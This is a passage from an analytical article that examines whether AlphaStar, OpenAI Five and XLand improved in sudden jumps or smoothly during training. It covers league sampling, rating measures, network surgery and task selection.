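|---|---|---|---|
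| Uniform | 1% | 97% | 90% |
| PFSP, p = 1/2 | 6% | 92% | 89% |
| PFSP, p = 1 | 31% | 71% | 84% |
| PFSP, p = 2 | 95% | 14% | 71% |

The counter-plan becomes the better choice when the exploiter's share passes about 12%. Under uniform sampling, the main agent would do best to ignore the exploiter and accept the occasional loss. With p = 2, the counter-plan's advantage (d in the growth equation) rises from −7 to +57 percentage points, so the best response flips. Unlike the flip in rock-paper-scissors, this one brings a large gain and so a strong push to change. Vinyals and colleagues designed the weighting to do this, because an agent training against a uniform mixture could ignore strong but rare counter-strategies.

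The result depends on p, and later projects use different values. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *An Introduction of mini-AlphaStar*, built a small version of the system from DeepMind's paper and pseudocode. Their main agents use the squared weight, as do the main agents in DI-engine, so p = 2 is a realistic choice. *FootsiesGym* (2026), a benchmark based on a fighting game, uses p = 1/2, which would leave the main agent in the example with its old plan. PFSP is also still used for strategy games, for instance in *Constrained Command-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Bandit Strategy Selection in Real-Time Strategy Games* (2026).

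The exploiter's share of the PFSP games also depends on how far ahead of the league the main agent is. If the main agent beat the hundred older snapshots only 80% of the time, the exploiter would get 17% of those games instead of 95%. An agent that beats nearly all of its pool therefore spends more of its training on a single new weakness. Even with 900 older snapshots, each beaten 98% of the time, the exploiter would still get 69%.

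As the main agent learns to beat the exploiter, the schedule returns to normal. If the agent keeps winning 98% of its games against the older snapshots, the exploiter's share is 86% when the agent wins half its games against the exploiter, 20% when it wins 90% and 1% when it wins 98%. But an agent that always used the counter-plan in the example would win only 90% against the older snapshots, and their combined weight would rise from 0.04 to 1. The exploiter's share would then fall to 8%, and the old plan would again win more games overall. The two pressures balance when the agent uses the counter-plan in about 93% of its games. A plan that scouts first, and defends only if the attack is coming, could do better than either. PFSP can thus start an abrupt change in strategy and also limit how much the agent's results against older snapshots get worse.

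The saving rules make the change even more abrupt. Main agents train against snapshots and current main agents, so they do not train against an exploiter while it is still learning. The exploiter may spend most of a day improving an attack before main agents face the finished version.

All of this is deduced from the league's rules. The paper does not chart the opponents' shares over time or count how many exploiters reached the 70% target before their steps ran out. Either record would show how often such episodes occurred in the league.

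### The main agents' ratings rose steadily

To measure progress, Vinyals and colleagues ran a tournament among the elite bot and all the players the league had created. The main agents' ratings rose steadily for all three races. The paper reports no plateau followed by a sudden climb, so AlphaStar's record shows no obvious jump in strength at the scale of days.

Measurement noise probably doesn't explain why the curve looks smooth. The team used about 130 million games to analyse the league. If those games were spread evenly over the roughly 400,000 pairs among 900 players, each pair would have played about 320, enough to estimate most win rates to within a few percentage points.

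The gaps between snapshots are a more serious limit. An agent observed the game about once every 370 milliseconds on average, so a ten-minute game took roughly 1,600 steps, and the 2 billion steps between snapshots correspond to about 1.2 million games. The learner used its data twice, so the number of different games may be half that. A main agent could lose to a new exploiter, work out a defence and recover all its strength between two consecutive points on the chart.

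The chart's scale can also hide smaller jumps. If a main agent gained 1,000 points over 88 snapshots, its average gain would be about 11 points per snapshot. A jump of 50 points in one interval would be more than four times that average, but on an axis that runs to 1,600 points it would span only about 3% of the chart's height, and a reader could easily mistake it for scatter.

The results for the three races are also not fully independent evidence, although the paper describes them as three independent experiments. The main agents played one another and trained against the same pool, so if that pool happened to contain no strong rush in the third week, none of the three faced one.

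For the same reason, a rating inside the league measures strength against the players the league produced. Main agents made up three of the twelve learners, so most of the snapshots were exploiters. If a main agent had a serious weakness that no exploiter had found, its rating would not reflect it. Even if an exploiter found the weakness later, the rating would barely change because it was based on so many opponents.

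To get a more independent measure, the team tested main agents against 17 strategies from outside the league, including a cannon rush (an early attack with defensive towers built in or near the enemy base) and early flying units. It trained these opponents in a separate run without exploiters and fixed each one to a strategy hand-picked from human play. The main agents beat a steadily increasing share of them. The chart's caption mistakenly refers to held-out agents that beat the main agents, but the axis label and main text make the correct meaning clear.

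This suggests, with some reservations, that the agents were becoming stronger in general. Each result is based on 160 games, which gives a standard error of about four percentage points near an even score, so a close match-up could change from failed to passed by chance. The opponents were new to the main agents, but their strategies came from human data, which had also shaped the main agents' training. The 17 strategies are also a small sample of what a StarCraft player might try.

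### The exploiters became weaker

The main exploiters' ratings fell as the main agents' ratings rose, which Vinyals and colleagues interpreted as a sign that the main agents had become more robust. A main exploiter that started on day 40 had the same imitation network and the same 22-hour maximum as one that started on day 2, but it faced main agents that had trained for five more weeks. If the main agents' weaknesses were becoming rarer, one would expect later exploiters to have lower ratings.

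One would also expect this if the exploiters were getting worse at finding weaknesses that still existed. In *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* (2023), Huang, Wu and colleagues reported that when they rebuilt AlphaStar's league, its exploiters gradually lost the ability to beat both the main agent and the league as a whole. They suggest that free exploration from the imitation network stops working against strong opponents. They then trained exploiters to follow particular strategies, some that the main agent already played well and some that it had hardly explored. These exploiters found weaknesses more effectively, so the main agents' apparent robustness had depended partly on how the exploiters searched. Their league was smaller than AlphaStar's, with each learner processing about 11,000 steps a second instead of 50,000, and exploiters with DeepMind's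 resources might have stayed effective for longer.

We cannot answer the question from the ratings, because an exploiter's rating is a poor measure of how well it exploits. An exploiter that beat the current main agents 80% of the time but lost to most other players would have served its purpose and still had a low rating. Czarnecki and colleagues mention AlphaStar's exploiters as a case where learning can meet a narrow target with a generally weak strategy. A better measure would be each exploiter's best win rate against the main agents from the same point in training.

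If weaknesses ran out, main agents late in training were under little pressure to change strategy. If the league became calm because the search missed weaknesses that remained, an outsider with a better search might still cause a sudden shift.

### New agents replaced old ones without a cycle

A third chart shows how the league's Nash mixture, the mix of players that is hardest to exploit, changed from day to day. The mixture puts most of its weight on recent players. Player 40, for example, entered the mixture when the training program saved it on day 20 and stayed for five days, until newer agents completely dominated it. Forty saves in 20 days is one every 12 hours, close to the 11 hours that the step counts imply, so the program saved about ten more snapshots in those five days.

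If the league had been cycling, old players would have returned to the Nash mixture whenever their strategies became useful again. Vinyals and colleagues found little weight on earlier players and concluded that the league neither cycled nor went backwards. This is good evidence of the direction of progress, but not of the size of each step. If each new snapshot beat every earlier one in only 51% of games, the Nash mixture would still put all its weight on the newest snapshot every time. The mixture would then change completely twice a day, even though the agents were improving by tiny amounts.

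The table of who beats whom, from which the team calculated the mixture, shows that newer main agents consistently beat older ones and the exploiters. The exploiters' results against one another contain many loops. Counting only loops of three players in which every win rate was at least 70%, the team found about 3,000,000 that included an exploiter and about 200 with only main agents.

Those raw counts exaggerate the difference, because the league contained far more exploiters than main agents. With a snapshot of each main agent every 12 hours, about 260 of the 900 players were main agents. About 3 million trios contain only main agents, while about 118 million include at least one exploiter. Loops make up roughly 2.5% of the trios with an exploiter and less than 0.01% of the others, so they are still nearly 400 times as common where exploiters are involved. The 70% threshold excludes loops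 with lower win rates, and main agents of similar strength could have many of those.

This pattern resembles the spinning top, with many styles that counter one another at lower skill levels and few at the top. But the training rules would produce some of it in any game. Exploiters specialise in beating particular targets and then restart from the imitation network, so they have little chance to develop an all-round defence. The table describes the strategies this league found, and a league with different rules might have found others.

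The same table could test more directly for sudden repairs. If an exploiter beats every snapshot of a main agent up to day 18 and loses to every later one, the main agent must have learned to counter it between two saves, within about 11 hours. If the win rates instead change gradually over ten snapshots, the repair took about five days. Vinyals and colleagues printed the table as a colour chart but did not report such an analysis, so the speed of individual repairs remains unknown.

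### Exploiters changed their armies quickly and main agents did not

The last chart of the training run shows the average number of each of 17 unit types, excluding workers, that the four Protoss learners built. The exploiters moved rapidly from one combination of units to another, while the main agent's choices changed more gradually over the 44 days.

The exploiters' record therefore contains strategy shifts but no lasting rise in strength. Resets probably caused many of the shifts. Each time the program reset an exploiter, its unit choices went back to those of the imitation network, so the curve labelled "main exploiter" joins dozens of separate learners. A shift could count as a discovery only if it happened between resets, and the published chart does not mark the resets.

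The program never reset the main agent, so that agent's smoother curve is more informative. If new exploiters often took up most of its training matches, as in the worked example, the main agent evidently adapted to them without replacing its army each time. It may have learned to scout earlier, place its units better or adjust the timing of its defence. A count of units would not show any of those changes. It also would not clearly show a switch to the cannon rush, because cannons are buildings and the chart leaves buildings out.

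Averages can also hide how much an agent's play varies between games. An agent that builds ten Stalkers and ten Zealots (two common ground units) in every game has the same average as one that builds twenty Stalkers in half its games and twenty Zealots in the other half. If the second agent began to choose between the two units based on what it scouted, its strategy would have changed considerably while its average stayed the same.

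### Human games supplied many of the strategies

AlphaStar probably avoided long plateaus partly because it did not have to invent most of its strategies. After the first round of imitation, the team trained the networks further on 16,000 winning games by players rated above 6,200, well into the top level of play. The resulting agents could already build every unit in the game, and their play varied widely between games.

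After that, the penalty for drifting from the imitation network and the main agents' extra reward for following human build orders kept these strategies in use. Each build order came from a replay and listed the first 20 buildings and units the player made. A second record covered everything that appeared during the game. Agents trained without these components were much weaker.

In the softmax example, raising a strategy's starting share from one in a million to 1% cuts the time needed to reach 10% from about 1,000,000/d to about 95/d. This removes most of the long flat stretch, so a later climb looks much less like a jump.

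DeepMind describes a related danger in training without such support, in which a learner concentrates on the strategies that improve quickly while the ones it neglects seem worse and worse. In the team's view, even a league with exploiters would have had almost no chance of developing successful strategies without some prior knowledge. AlphaStar's steady curves come from a learner that refined and chose among strategies people had already worked out, so they are weak evidence about a system that must discover its strategies from nothing.

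### Early rushes gave way to economic play

In January 2019, DeepMind had also described changes of strategy in an earlier version of the league, a 14-day run in which all the agents played Protoss on a single map. New agents branched off from existing ones, and each had its own learning objective. One might train to beat a particular rival, and another to beat a range of opponents while building more of a certain unit.

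Early in that run, agents in the league favoured what players call "cheese", risky attacks that win quickly if the opponent is unprepared. These included fast rushes with Photon Cannons or with Dark Templars, which are invisible without special detectors. Agents abandoned these attacks as training went on. Later agents built more workers than usual to strengthen their economies, or sacrificed two Oracles (fast flying raiders) to disrupt the enemy's workers. According to DeepMind, some new competitors refined an older strategy, while others found "drastically new strategies" with different build orders, armies and ways of controlling units.

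This is the clearest description of strategy shifts in either AlphaStar league. The account also includes a chart of estimated strength, which rises steadily from about 3,000 MMR for the imitation agents to nearly 7,000 after two weeks. The curve has no visible break where the league's best mixture came to contain different kinds of player, which suggests that large changes in style can occur while strength rises smoothly.

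Progress looked much less even to outsiders. In February 2019, the machine-learning researcher Alex Irpan wrote in *An Overdue Post on AlphaStar, Part 2* that AlphaStar took almost three years of research to beat its first professional, but just seven more days of training to beat a stronger one. DeepMind's chart shows both wins on the same steady climb.

DeepMind's examples match the invented game of attackers, defenders and investors, in which investing overtakes the early attack once enough of the pool can defend. But economic play also takes more skill, because a player has to survive the early minutes and then manage a larger base and army. The league may have moved toward economic play because the opponents had changed, because the agents had become good enough to make it work, or both. Researchers could help separate these explanations by making a saved early agent follow the economic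 plan against the late league. A win would favor the change in opponents, while a loss because the agent could not carry out the plan would favor the improvement in skill.

DeepMind's account doesn't show how sudden the changes were, because it gives no dates for the disappearance of the rushes and no count of how many new competitors were refinements of earlier ones. The chart of units describes the Nash mixture, which can move all its weight to a new player that is only slightly better. An animation follows one agent as its choice of units changes, but DeepMind picked that agent because it later played a professional. Agents also had separate objectives, and an agent rewarded for building a certain unit may adopt it without having discovered anything.

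The league moved away from rushes, but its later agents could not always stop them. Huang and colleagues point to replays in which strong human players easily beat the later, 44-day version of AlphaStar with cannon rushes. PFSP gives zero weight to a rush that the main agent beats every time, so that rush drops out of the agent's PFSP games. The main agent then gets no practice against rushes unless an exploiter develops a better one.

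## OpenAI Five's ten-month training record

AlphaStar's main agents improved steadily, but they learned from human replays and exploiters. OpenAI Five had neither, so it had to find its own strategies. Berner and colleagues ran the experiment from 30 June 2018 to 22 April 2019, and the agent trained for about 180 days of that time. They then trained a second agent, Rerun, from scratch as a check.

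### Past opponents and the speed of progress

For the 20% of games that OpenAI Five played against older versions, the training program chose the opponent by a quality score. If opponent i has the score q_i, its chance of selection p_i is proportional to e^(q_i), so one extra point makes a version about 2.7 times as likely to play. Each new snapshot started with the highest score then in the pool. A past version that won a game kept its score. When it lost, the program lowered the score:

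q_i ← q_i − η/(N·p_i)

where N is the number of past versions and η is a constant, 0.01. Dividing by p_i corrects for how seldom some versions play. A version with half the chance of selection loses twice as many points per defeat, so in the long run only its results matter. If the agent beats version i in a share w_i of their games, the average fall per game against the pool is p_i × w_i × η/(N·p_i), or η·w_i/N. Apart from the arrival of new snapshots, the opponents' shares therefore follow the same growth equation as the rare strategies discussed earlier. Versions that the agent finds harder than average spread through the schedule, and easy ones fade.

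This scheme reacts far more weakly to a troublesome opponent than AlphaStar's PFSP does. A past version that won every game would keep its score, but new snapshots would keep entering the pool with the same score. OpenAI (2019) reports an average of 250 years of play per day, or about 2.9 million games of 45 minutes, of which some 580,000 were against past versions. Training produced roughly 120 snapshots a day. If the pool holds 1,000 versions and the agent wins half its games against the newest ones, their scores fall by 0.01 × 0.5 × 580,000/1,000 = 2.9 points a day. The unbeatable version then shares the games against past versions with the equivalent of about 40 recent snapshots, so it gets about 2% of them, or 0.5% of all games. In the PFSP example, a new exploiter took up to 63% of a main agent's schedule. An abrupt change in OpenAI Five's strategy would more likely have come from the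 games it played against itself.

The distribution of selection chances across past versions also indicates how fast the agent is improving. Berner and colleagues plotted this distribution at several points in early training. When the agent improves quickly, even recent versions lose nearly every game, so the chance of selection drops steeply with age. When it improves slowly, much older versions still win often enough to be selected. The later distributions include many more past versions, which suggests that progress slowed after a warm-up period. A gradual drop could also mean that the agent had forgotten how to beat its old versions, so the distribution should be checked against a skill rating.

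A sudden jump in strength should appear in this chart as a gap between the scores of versions saved before and after it. If an agent went overnight from winning half its games against recent versions to winning all of them, every version from before that night would lose points at the same high rate, and every later version would lose them more slowly. Anyone with the stored scores could look for such gaps across the ten months.

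### The early rise and the late bend in the rating

OpenAI Five's rating curve rises very fast near the start, to about 200 of its eventual 254 points. Much later, it has an inflection point at about 600 petaflop/s-days. (One petaflop/s-day is the work of a computer that does 10^15 operations a second for a day. OpenAI Five had used about 770 when it beat the world champions, OG.)

Berner and colleagues suspect that the early rise comes partly from the rating scale. A lead of 8.3 points means an 80% win rate anywhere on the scale, but the first points are easier to gain because learning to beat a bad player consistently is easier than learning to beat a good one.

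The horizontal axis probably also makes OpenAI Five's early gains look more sudden. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Google DeepMind's Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) trained agents on two single-player games and calculated Elo ratings by treating the higher score on the same level as a win. Each tenfold increase in computing raised the best rating by about 241 points in one game and 224 in the other. If OpenAI Five had followed a similar rule, it would have gained as much between 7.7 and 77 petaflop/s-days as between 77 and 770. On an evenly spaced axis, the first of those gains would look like a leap because it takes up only 9% of the width.

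Raw game scores can mislead even more. *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (Hilton, Tang and Schulman, 2023) gives the example of StarPilot, a shooting game with one point per enemy destroyed. An agent needs some skill at aiming and dodging to reach 5 or 10 points, but not much more to reach 15 or 20, so the score can rise faster even when learning does not speed up. The team also trained networks of many sizes on one-against-one Dota 2 and found that the networks' progress followed a smooth power law after an initial period. This is weaker evidence against jumps than it seems, because the team measured an agent's strength by the least compute needed to reach the same performance, and on that measure the best agents at each compute budget form a straight line by definition.

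Ratings can also follow a smooth trend when learning is irregular. In one of Zheng and colleagues' games, the best network size did not grow steadily with the computing budget, even though the ratings followed their trend. The researchers connect this to ray interference, in which progress on one part of a task holds back learning on another.

Berner and colleagues believe that the late bend comes partly from how they rated the policy. They rated every version on the final edition of the game, 7.21d. On 14 December 2018, they gave the policy control of buyback, which lets a player pay gold to revive a dead hero at once. Hand-written rules had made that decision until then. On 20 December, training moved to Dota 7.20, which changed the map and added items. Versions from before those dates were therefore rated with an action and a map they had never practised with.

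Suppose the agent really gains one point every ten days, and the unfamiliar rules lower each old version's rating by five points. Until the switch, the curve has the right slope but is five points too low. The agent then takes 20 days to learn the new rules, which removes the handicap. Its measured rating rises by seven points in those 20 days instead of two. In the test games, the newer version beats the one from 20 days earlier about 76% of the time, while general improvement alone would produce a win rate of only 58%. The curve then returns to its old slope.

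The extra five points in this example show that the agent got better at the current edition, but they came from a change in what it practised. They would appear at the switch even if its learning never sped up. Rating the agents on the old edition as well would reverse the handicap, and the two curves together would give a range for the real improvement. OpenAI acknowledges the same bias in a headline result, the 99.9% win rate of the April 2019 version against the August 2018 version, and adds that it had no other way to compare agents trained on different editions.

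The bend would also look different if the curve were plotted against calendar time. The first 600 petaflop/s-days took about 173 days and the last 170 took 114 days, so the compute used per day fell by more than half. Relative to the earlier part of the curve, a rise after the bend therefore looks more than twice as steep on the published compute axis as it would on a calendar axis.

### How OpenAI kept the curve smooth

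Any change to the network's inputs, its size or the rules of the game could have undone months of training. To prevent this, OpenAI used a technique called surgery, which converts a trained network into a new one that initially plays the same way.

Adding an input is the easiest case. A layer of the network multiplies each input by a set of weights and adds up the results, so if the engineers set the new input's weights to zero, the agent plays exactly as before. Training can then change those weights if the input proves useful. To add units inside the network, the engineers gave them random incoming weights and set their outgoing weights to zero. Raiman, Zhang and Dennison (2019), in *Neural Network Surgery with Sets*, automated the search for weights that could be kept. When they added 12 inputs per hero to the network that had played OG, the method carried over 98.68% of its parameters.

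Exact conversion was not always possible. On 26 August 2018, Berner and colleagues doubled the size of the network's main memory layer, which feeds its output back into itself. This increased the whole network from about 44 million to 157 million parameters. If the new weights had started at zero, the new units would all have stayed identical, and large random weights would have disrupted the agent's play, so the team chose the largest random weights that did not noticeably lower the rating. The team also kept the learning rate at zero for several hours after a surgery so that the training system could settle before the network began to change.

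Some surgeries deliberately changed behaviour. OpenAI (2018) describes an early problem with wards, items players place on the map to see the surrounding area. The agent often dropped them in the direction it was walking, apparently because one part of the network chose both where to walk and where to put wards. Engineers duplicated that part so that training could adjust each copy separately. If the agent's use of wards improved quickly afterwards, competition would not have been the only cause.

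New actions needed more care. When the team first let the policy control buyback, it used buyback worse than the rules that had controlled it before. Both sides in the training games now misused it, the agent adapted its whole strategy to such games, and its skill dropped significantly. The team fixed this by annealing, slowly raising the share of training games that included the new action from 0% to 100%. If the rating fell along the way, they went back and raised the share more slowly. New game versions often didn't need annealing, because the old policy played them well enough to adapt.

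The smoothness of the record is therefore partly engineered. Without annealing, the curve would have contained a sudden fall and perhaps a fast recovery. The team also undid failed surgeries and left them out of its list of changes. When improvement levelled off, staff tried new training settings, kept those that helped and reversed others. These changes cut plateaus short and may have caused some of the climbs that followed. The curve reflects staff decisions as well as the system's learning, so it cannot show how long an unattended run would have stayed on a plateau.

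At least one sudden gain came from outside the learning process. While debugging a failed surgery, a team member set 128 learned parameters to zero, and the altered agent won about 55% of its games against the original, a gain of a little over one rating point. Berner and colleagues could not explain why zero was a special value for those parameters.

### Rerun, with the game held fixed

Rerun removed most of these complications. It started from random play on 18 May 2019 with the final edition of the game and the final network, and only four important training settings changed during the run. It eventually won over 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five, using 150 petaflop/s-days of compute, while the original had used 770 by the time of the OG match.

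The paper gives two end dates for the run, 12 June in the main text and 12 July in an appendix. July must be right, because the paper also says the run lasted two months and lists a change of settings on day 42, which was 29 June.

| Days | Rating | Average gain per day | Change that began at the start of the period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–13 | 0 to 210 | 16.2 | None (starting settings) |
| 13–20 | 210 to 232 | 3.1 | Team spirit from 0.3 to 0.8 |
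| 20–33 | 232 to 245 | 1.0 | Reward horizon from 180 to 360 seconds |
| 33–42 | 245 to 258 | 1.4 | Entropy bonus from 0.01 to 0.001 |

Team spirit sets how much the five heroes share their rewards. At 0 each hero keeps its own reward, and at 1 all five receive the team average. The reward horizon sets how far into the future rewards count when the agent evaluates an action. The entropy bonus is a small reward for varied choices. Each change took one or two days to phase in. On day 42, OpenAI began cutting the learning rate to a tenth.

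Rerun also improved quickly at first, although the rules never changed, so new versions of the game cannot explain the fast early rise. It gained 8.3 points about twice a day in the first 13 days, but between days 20 and 33 it took more than eight days to gain the same amount.

Rerun's improvement then sped up again. It gained 13 points from day 33 to day 42, more than the 9 or so expected at the earlier pace. Each rating is based on 750 games, so the sampling error is only about half a point and the difference is probably real. The rate also varies when measured by iterations (32 network updates each) instead of days. The gains in the last three periods correspond to 118, 48 and 131 points per tenfold increase in iterations, whereas a steady trend of the kind Zheng and colleagues found would give the same number each time.

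The most likely cause is the cut in the entropy bonus on day 33. An agent with a smaller bonus for varied play can choose its best action more consistently, which makes it stronger even if it has learned no new strategy. But no second copy of Rerun continued with the old bonus for comparison, so the timing is only suggestive evidence. The slowdown after day 13 also lacks a comparison run, so it may be unrelated to team spirit.

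Repeated runs are a better guide to whether jumps happen by chance. Berner and colleagues trained four agents with identical settings for about a week, at an eighth of Rerun's scale, and found that the ratings typically differed by about 2 points. If each run had made a 10-point jump on a random day, the standard deviation would have been about 5 points when half of them had jumped. Early training therefore seems to contain no large jumps with unpredictable timing. This comparison would not reveal jumps that come at the same point in every run or jumps that come later in training.

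The agent's knowledge of the game also grew gradually. *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five* (Raiman, Zhang and Wolski, 2019) used small additional networks to predict coming events from the agent's internal memory at different stages of training. Predictions of which enemy buildings the agent's team would destroy stopped improving by version 10,000, around day 9 of Rerun. Predictions of the enemy's successes kept improving until version 56,000, near the end, so the agent was apparently still learning to anticipate its opponents long after its rating had stopped climbing steeply. However, these tests measure information in the network's memory, and an agent may have information for some time before it acts on it.

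Rerun's success also shows that a run's training history affected its final skill. The original run used five times as much compute but levelled off at a lower skill. Part of Rerun's advantage came from lessons learned during the first run, such as which settings to use and when, but the original also had those settings by the end and still could not catch up.

### Changes of style, with and without dates

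The evidence about strategy is much thinner than the evidence about strength.

| Change | What has a date | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| First human-like tactics | Hours to days into an earlier run | OpenAI's description |
| Team fights give way to gathering resources | Nothing | Human players' comments |
| Constant attack with extra couriers | End of the rule, about 18 August 2018 | OpenAI's description |
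| Five heroes stay in one lane | The remedy, in use by 25 June 2018 | Staff observation |
| Learning to fight Roshan | Roshan's addition, by July 2018 | Description of the remedy |
| Use of Divine Rapier | The item's addition, 28 November 2018 | Falling reward and rating in Rerun |

Most of these dates record changes made by engineers. Only the first row is about the agent's own behaviour, and its timing is rough. In June 2018, OpenAI (2018) reported that heroes wandered aimlessly in the first games. After several hours of training, they were gathering resources and fighting over the middle of the map. After several days, they consistently used basic human tactics, and later they became good at attacking as a group of five. These changes could have been abrupt or gradual.

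The main change in the agent's style during the ten months is undated. According to Berner and colleagues, the agent at first favoured large team fights over gathering resources, and it either won in under 20 minutes or fell behind and lost slowly. Later, it concentrated resources on its strongest heroes and avoided fights when it was behind.

The lengths of OpenAI Five's games against strong human teams give a rough idea of when it learned to win long games. In August 2018, its three wins all took less than 25 minutes and its five losses all took more than 35. In October, it beat Team Lithium in three games, two of which lasted over 48 minutes, so by then it could evidently win a long game. Eleven games against different teams cannot show whether it gained this ability in a week or over two months.

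The rules had also changed in between. Until mid-August, each hero had its own invulnerable courier, a unit that delivers items. OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018) attributes the agent's high-pressure style to these couriers, which kept bringing healing items so the heroes never had to retreat. Then the team switched to the normal rule of one vulnerable courier per side. That switch, rather than a discovery in self-play, may have made a more patient style the best response.

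The habit of moving as a group of five along a single lane, one of the three paths between the bases, must have appeared before the ten-month run, because OpenAI described a remedy for it five days before the run began. Berner and colleagues call the habit a large local minimum, meaning that small departures from it score worse even though a complete change would score better. Fighting together brought quick rewards but gave up the resources in the other lanes. The remedy was to assign heroes to lanes at random and penalise them for leaving. A later comparison of runs with and without lane assignments showed little benefit, which suggests that the final system would have avoided the habit anyway.

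Roshan, a powerful monster that belongs to neither team, posed the same difficulty more severely. Early agents lost to it every time and learned to stay away, so they no longer tried to fight it once they were strong enough to win. The team then set Roshan's health at random between zero and the normal value in each training game and let the agent observe it. If all values are equally likely, an agent that can defeat Roshan at up to 20% health can succeed in a fifth of games, and that share rises smoothly towards 100% as the agent grows stronger. If Roshan always had full health, the share would stay at zero until the agent was nearly strong enough. OpenAI had added Roshan to the game by July 2018, but there is no published count of how often the agents fought it.

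A more precisely dated strategy shift comes from OpenAI's earlier bot for one-against-one games. During a tournament week in 2017, staff tested a new version on the Wednesday, and it seemed weaker at first because it lost a lot of health at the start. According to OpenAI's *More on Dota 2*, they considered going back to an older version until they noticed how well it played afterwards. The bot had learned to bait its opponents into attacking. It then learned to counter this trick through further self-play.

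Berner and colleagues saw both the reward and the rating fall when Rerun's agents began to use Divine Rapier, a valuable item that drops when its owner dies and that anyone can then pick up. When the item was banned, the rating kept rising. They hypothesize that the original run avoided this problem because they added Rapier only after raising team spirit to 1, where a hero's reward is the same whichever teammate earns it. In Rerun, team spirit never went above 0.8, so an item that changed hands could make each hero's rewards more erratic and harder to predict.

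## XLand's five generations of agents

During OpenAI Five's training, engineers changed the game and the network by hand. In XLand, the training program gave each agent a new task about once a second. According to DeepMind's *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021), a summary for general readers, each agent in the last generation trained for 200 billion steps on 3.4 million tasks. Each agent ran 50,000 steps a second and spent an average of about 59,000 steps, or 65 episodes, on each task. A new strategy in XLand could therefore come from a change in the tasks as easily as from a change in the opponents.

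### The space of possible tasks

Each task consists of a world, any co-players and a goal for each player. Goals are built from four relations (near, on, seeing and holding), which give 212 basic conditions when applied to the players, the floors and nine coloured objects. In the test games, a goal offers up to three ways to earn reward, each requiring up to three conditions at once. Stooke and colleagues calculate that this allows more than 10^37 two-player games, and that a nine-by-nine-tile world has more than 10^16 possible layouts. Each player also carries a gadget that either freezes an object for five seconds or sends an object or player back to its starting place.

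Some of these games are non-transitive by design. In one, a player earns reward for holding a yellow, purple or black sphere, unless the opponent holds the same colour or the colour that counters it. Purple counters yellow, black counters purple, and yellow counters black.

The team wanted the task space to be smooth, so that a small change to a task would make a small change in its difficulty. An agent that fails at a hard task can then practise on similar, easier ones, so it needs less time to discover a strategy that random play would almost never find. The team proved a version of this smoothness for goals. They defined a game's exploration difficulty as the share of all combinations of true and false conditions in which nobody earns reward. If two goals give different rewards for one combination in eight, their difficulties differ by at most one eighth.

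A change that is small by this count can still require a large change in how the player acts. Suppose the goal is to have a purple cube near both a yellow cube and a black one. Pushing all three into a pile is enough. If the goal also requires that the yellow and black cubes not be near each other, only one of the eight combinations earns reward instead of two, so the difficulty rises only from 6/8 to 7/8. But the pile no longer works, and the player has to put the purple cube between the other two.

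### Three loops on three timescales

Training has three nested loops. The innermost loop works over seconds, using reinforcement learning to adjust each agent's network so that the agent earns more reward on its current tasks.

The middle loop works over hours and decides what those tasks are. The program proposes a task at random, then runs ten episodes with the agent and ten with a player that acts at random. The agent trains on the task only if it passes three tests:

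- *It is not too easy.* The agent's reward exceeds a high mark in fewer than a set share of its episodes.
- *It is not too hard.* The agent beats the random player by a set margin in more than a set share of its episodes.
- *Random play is not enough.* The random player's average reward is below a set limit.

Rewards range from 0 to 900, the number of steps in an episode. In an example from Stooke and colleagues, no episode's reward may exceed 450, the agent must reach a margin of 2 in all ten episodes, and the random player has a limit of 5.

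The best thresholds may change as an agent improves, so each agent has its own, and population-based training varies them. About every half hour, the program compares the agents in the population. In the later generations, it looks for an agent that scores at least as well as another on three summary measures and more than 1% better on their total. It replaces the worse agent's network, settings and task list with copies of the better one's, then randomly alters some of the settings. The weaker agent's rating then jumps, although no network has learned anything new. Tracking jumps in strength therefore requires following each network and its ancestors, because the network in a numbered slot of the population may be replaced.

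The outermost loop runs over days. Each new generation starts with fresh networks. For the first 4 billion steps, or about 22 hours, training pushes each student's action probabilities towards those of the previous generation's best agent. That agent also joins the pool of co-players. The push applies only while the student isn't earning reward, so it mainly helps the student find rewards.

### How task selection can speed up a change

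AlphaStar's PFSP could quickly fill a main agent's schedule with one difficult opponent. XLand's second test can similarly fill training with one kind of task that the agent is beginning to master. The table shows how often such a task would pass if the random player never succeeds.

| Agent succeeds in | Passes if one success in ten is enough | Passes if all ten must succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of episodes | 10% | 0% |
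| 10% | 65% | 0% |
| 50% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 100% | 11% |
| 95% | 100% | 60% |

The agents began training with the lenient rule. Under this rule, an agent whose success rate on a kind of task rises from 1% to 10% gets that kind of task nearly seven times as often, and the extra practice may raise its success rate further. Under the strict rule, a rise from 80% to 95% has almost as strong an effect. The first test has the opposite effect, because tasks fail it when the agent does too well. If no episode may exceed the high mark and the agent exceeds it in 20% of episodes, only 11% of such tasks pass. Practice on a skill can therefore start and stop quite abruptly, even though the rules contain no instruction to switch skills.

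Under the lenient rule, a task that the agent solves once in a million episodes would pass only about once in 100,000 proposals, so the agent has to develop the necessary skill through related tasks.

The published record only partly tests this implication of the rules. Stooke and colleagues charted five properties of the training tasks over time and found trends that nobody had programmed. From generation 3 onwards, the co-players became stronger and the games more competitive, with fewer alternative ways to earn reward. Agents also gradually had to change more conditions before they could earn any reward. But a chart of averages over all tasks would barely show one skill entering or leaving the schedule.

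### Participation and normalised percentiles

XLand has no single score because tasks differ so much in the reward they offer. The team therefore used two kinds of measure.

*Participation* is the percentage of tasks in which the agent earns any reward. One rewarded step counts as much as 900, so if the goal is to be near a purple sphere, an agent that merely wanders past the sphere participates in the task. Participation also depends on how many episodes the testers run. An agent that earns any reward in 1% of its episodes has a 1% chance of participating if it plays once, and a 63% chance if it plays 100 times.

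*Normalised percentiles* measure how well the agent plays. For each game, the team divides the agent's reward by the highest reward that a mixture of known agents can get. If the agent earns 300 and the best mixture earns 400, the agent's normalised score is 75%. The team then takes percentiles of these scores across games, so a 10th percentile of 75% means that the agent scores at least 75% in nine games out of ten.

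The percentiles also contain a hidden threshold. An agent that earns nothing in 11 games out of 100 has a 10th percentile of zero, however well it plays the other 89. If it learns to score in two of those 11 games, its 10th percentile rises to its lowest non-zero score, which might be 20%. That would look like a jump on a chart, even though the agent has only learned two more games. The team also ignores everything above the median when it compares agents. If an agent suddenly doubled its score in a game it already played better than most others, none of the team's percentile figures would change.

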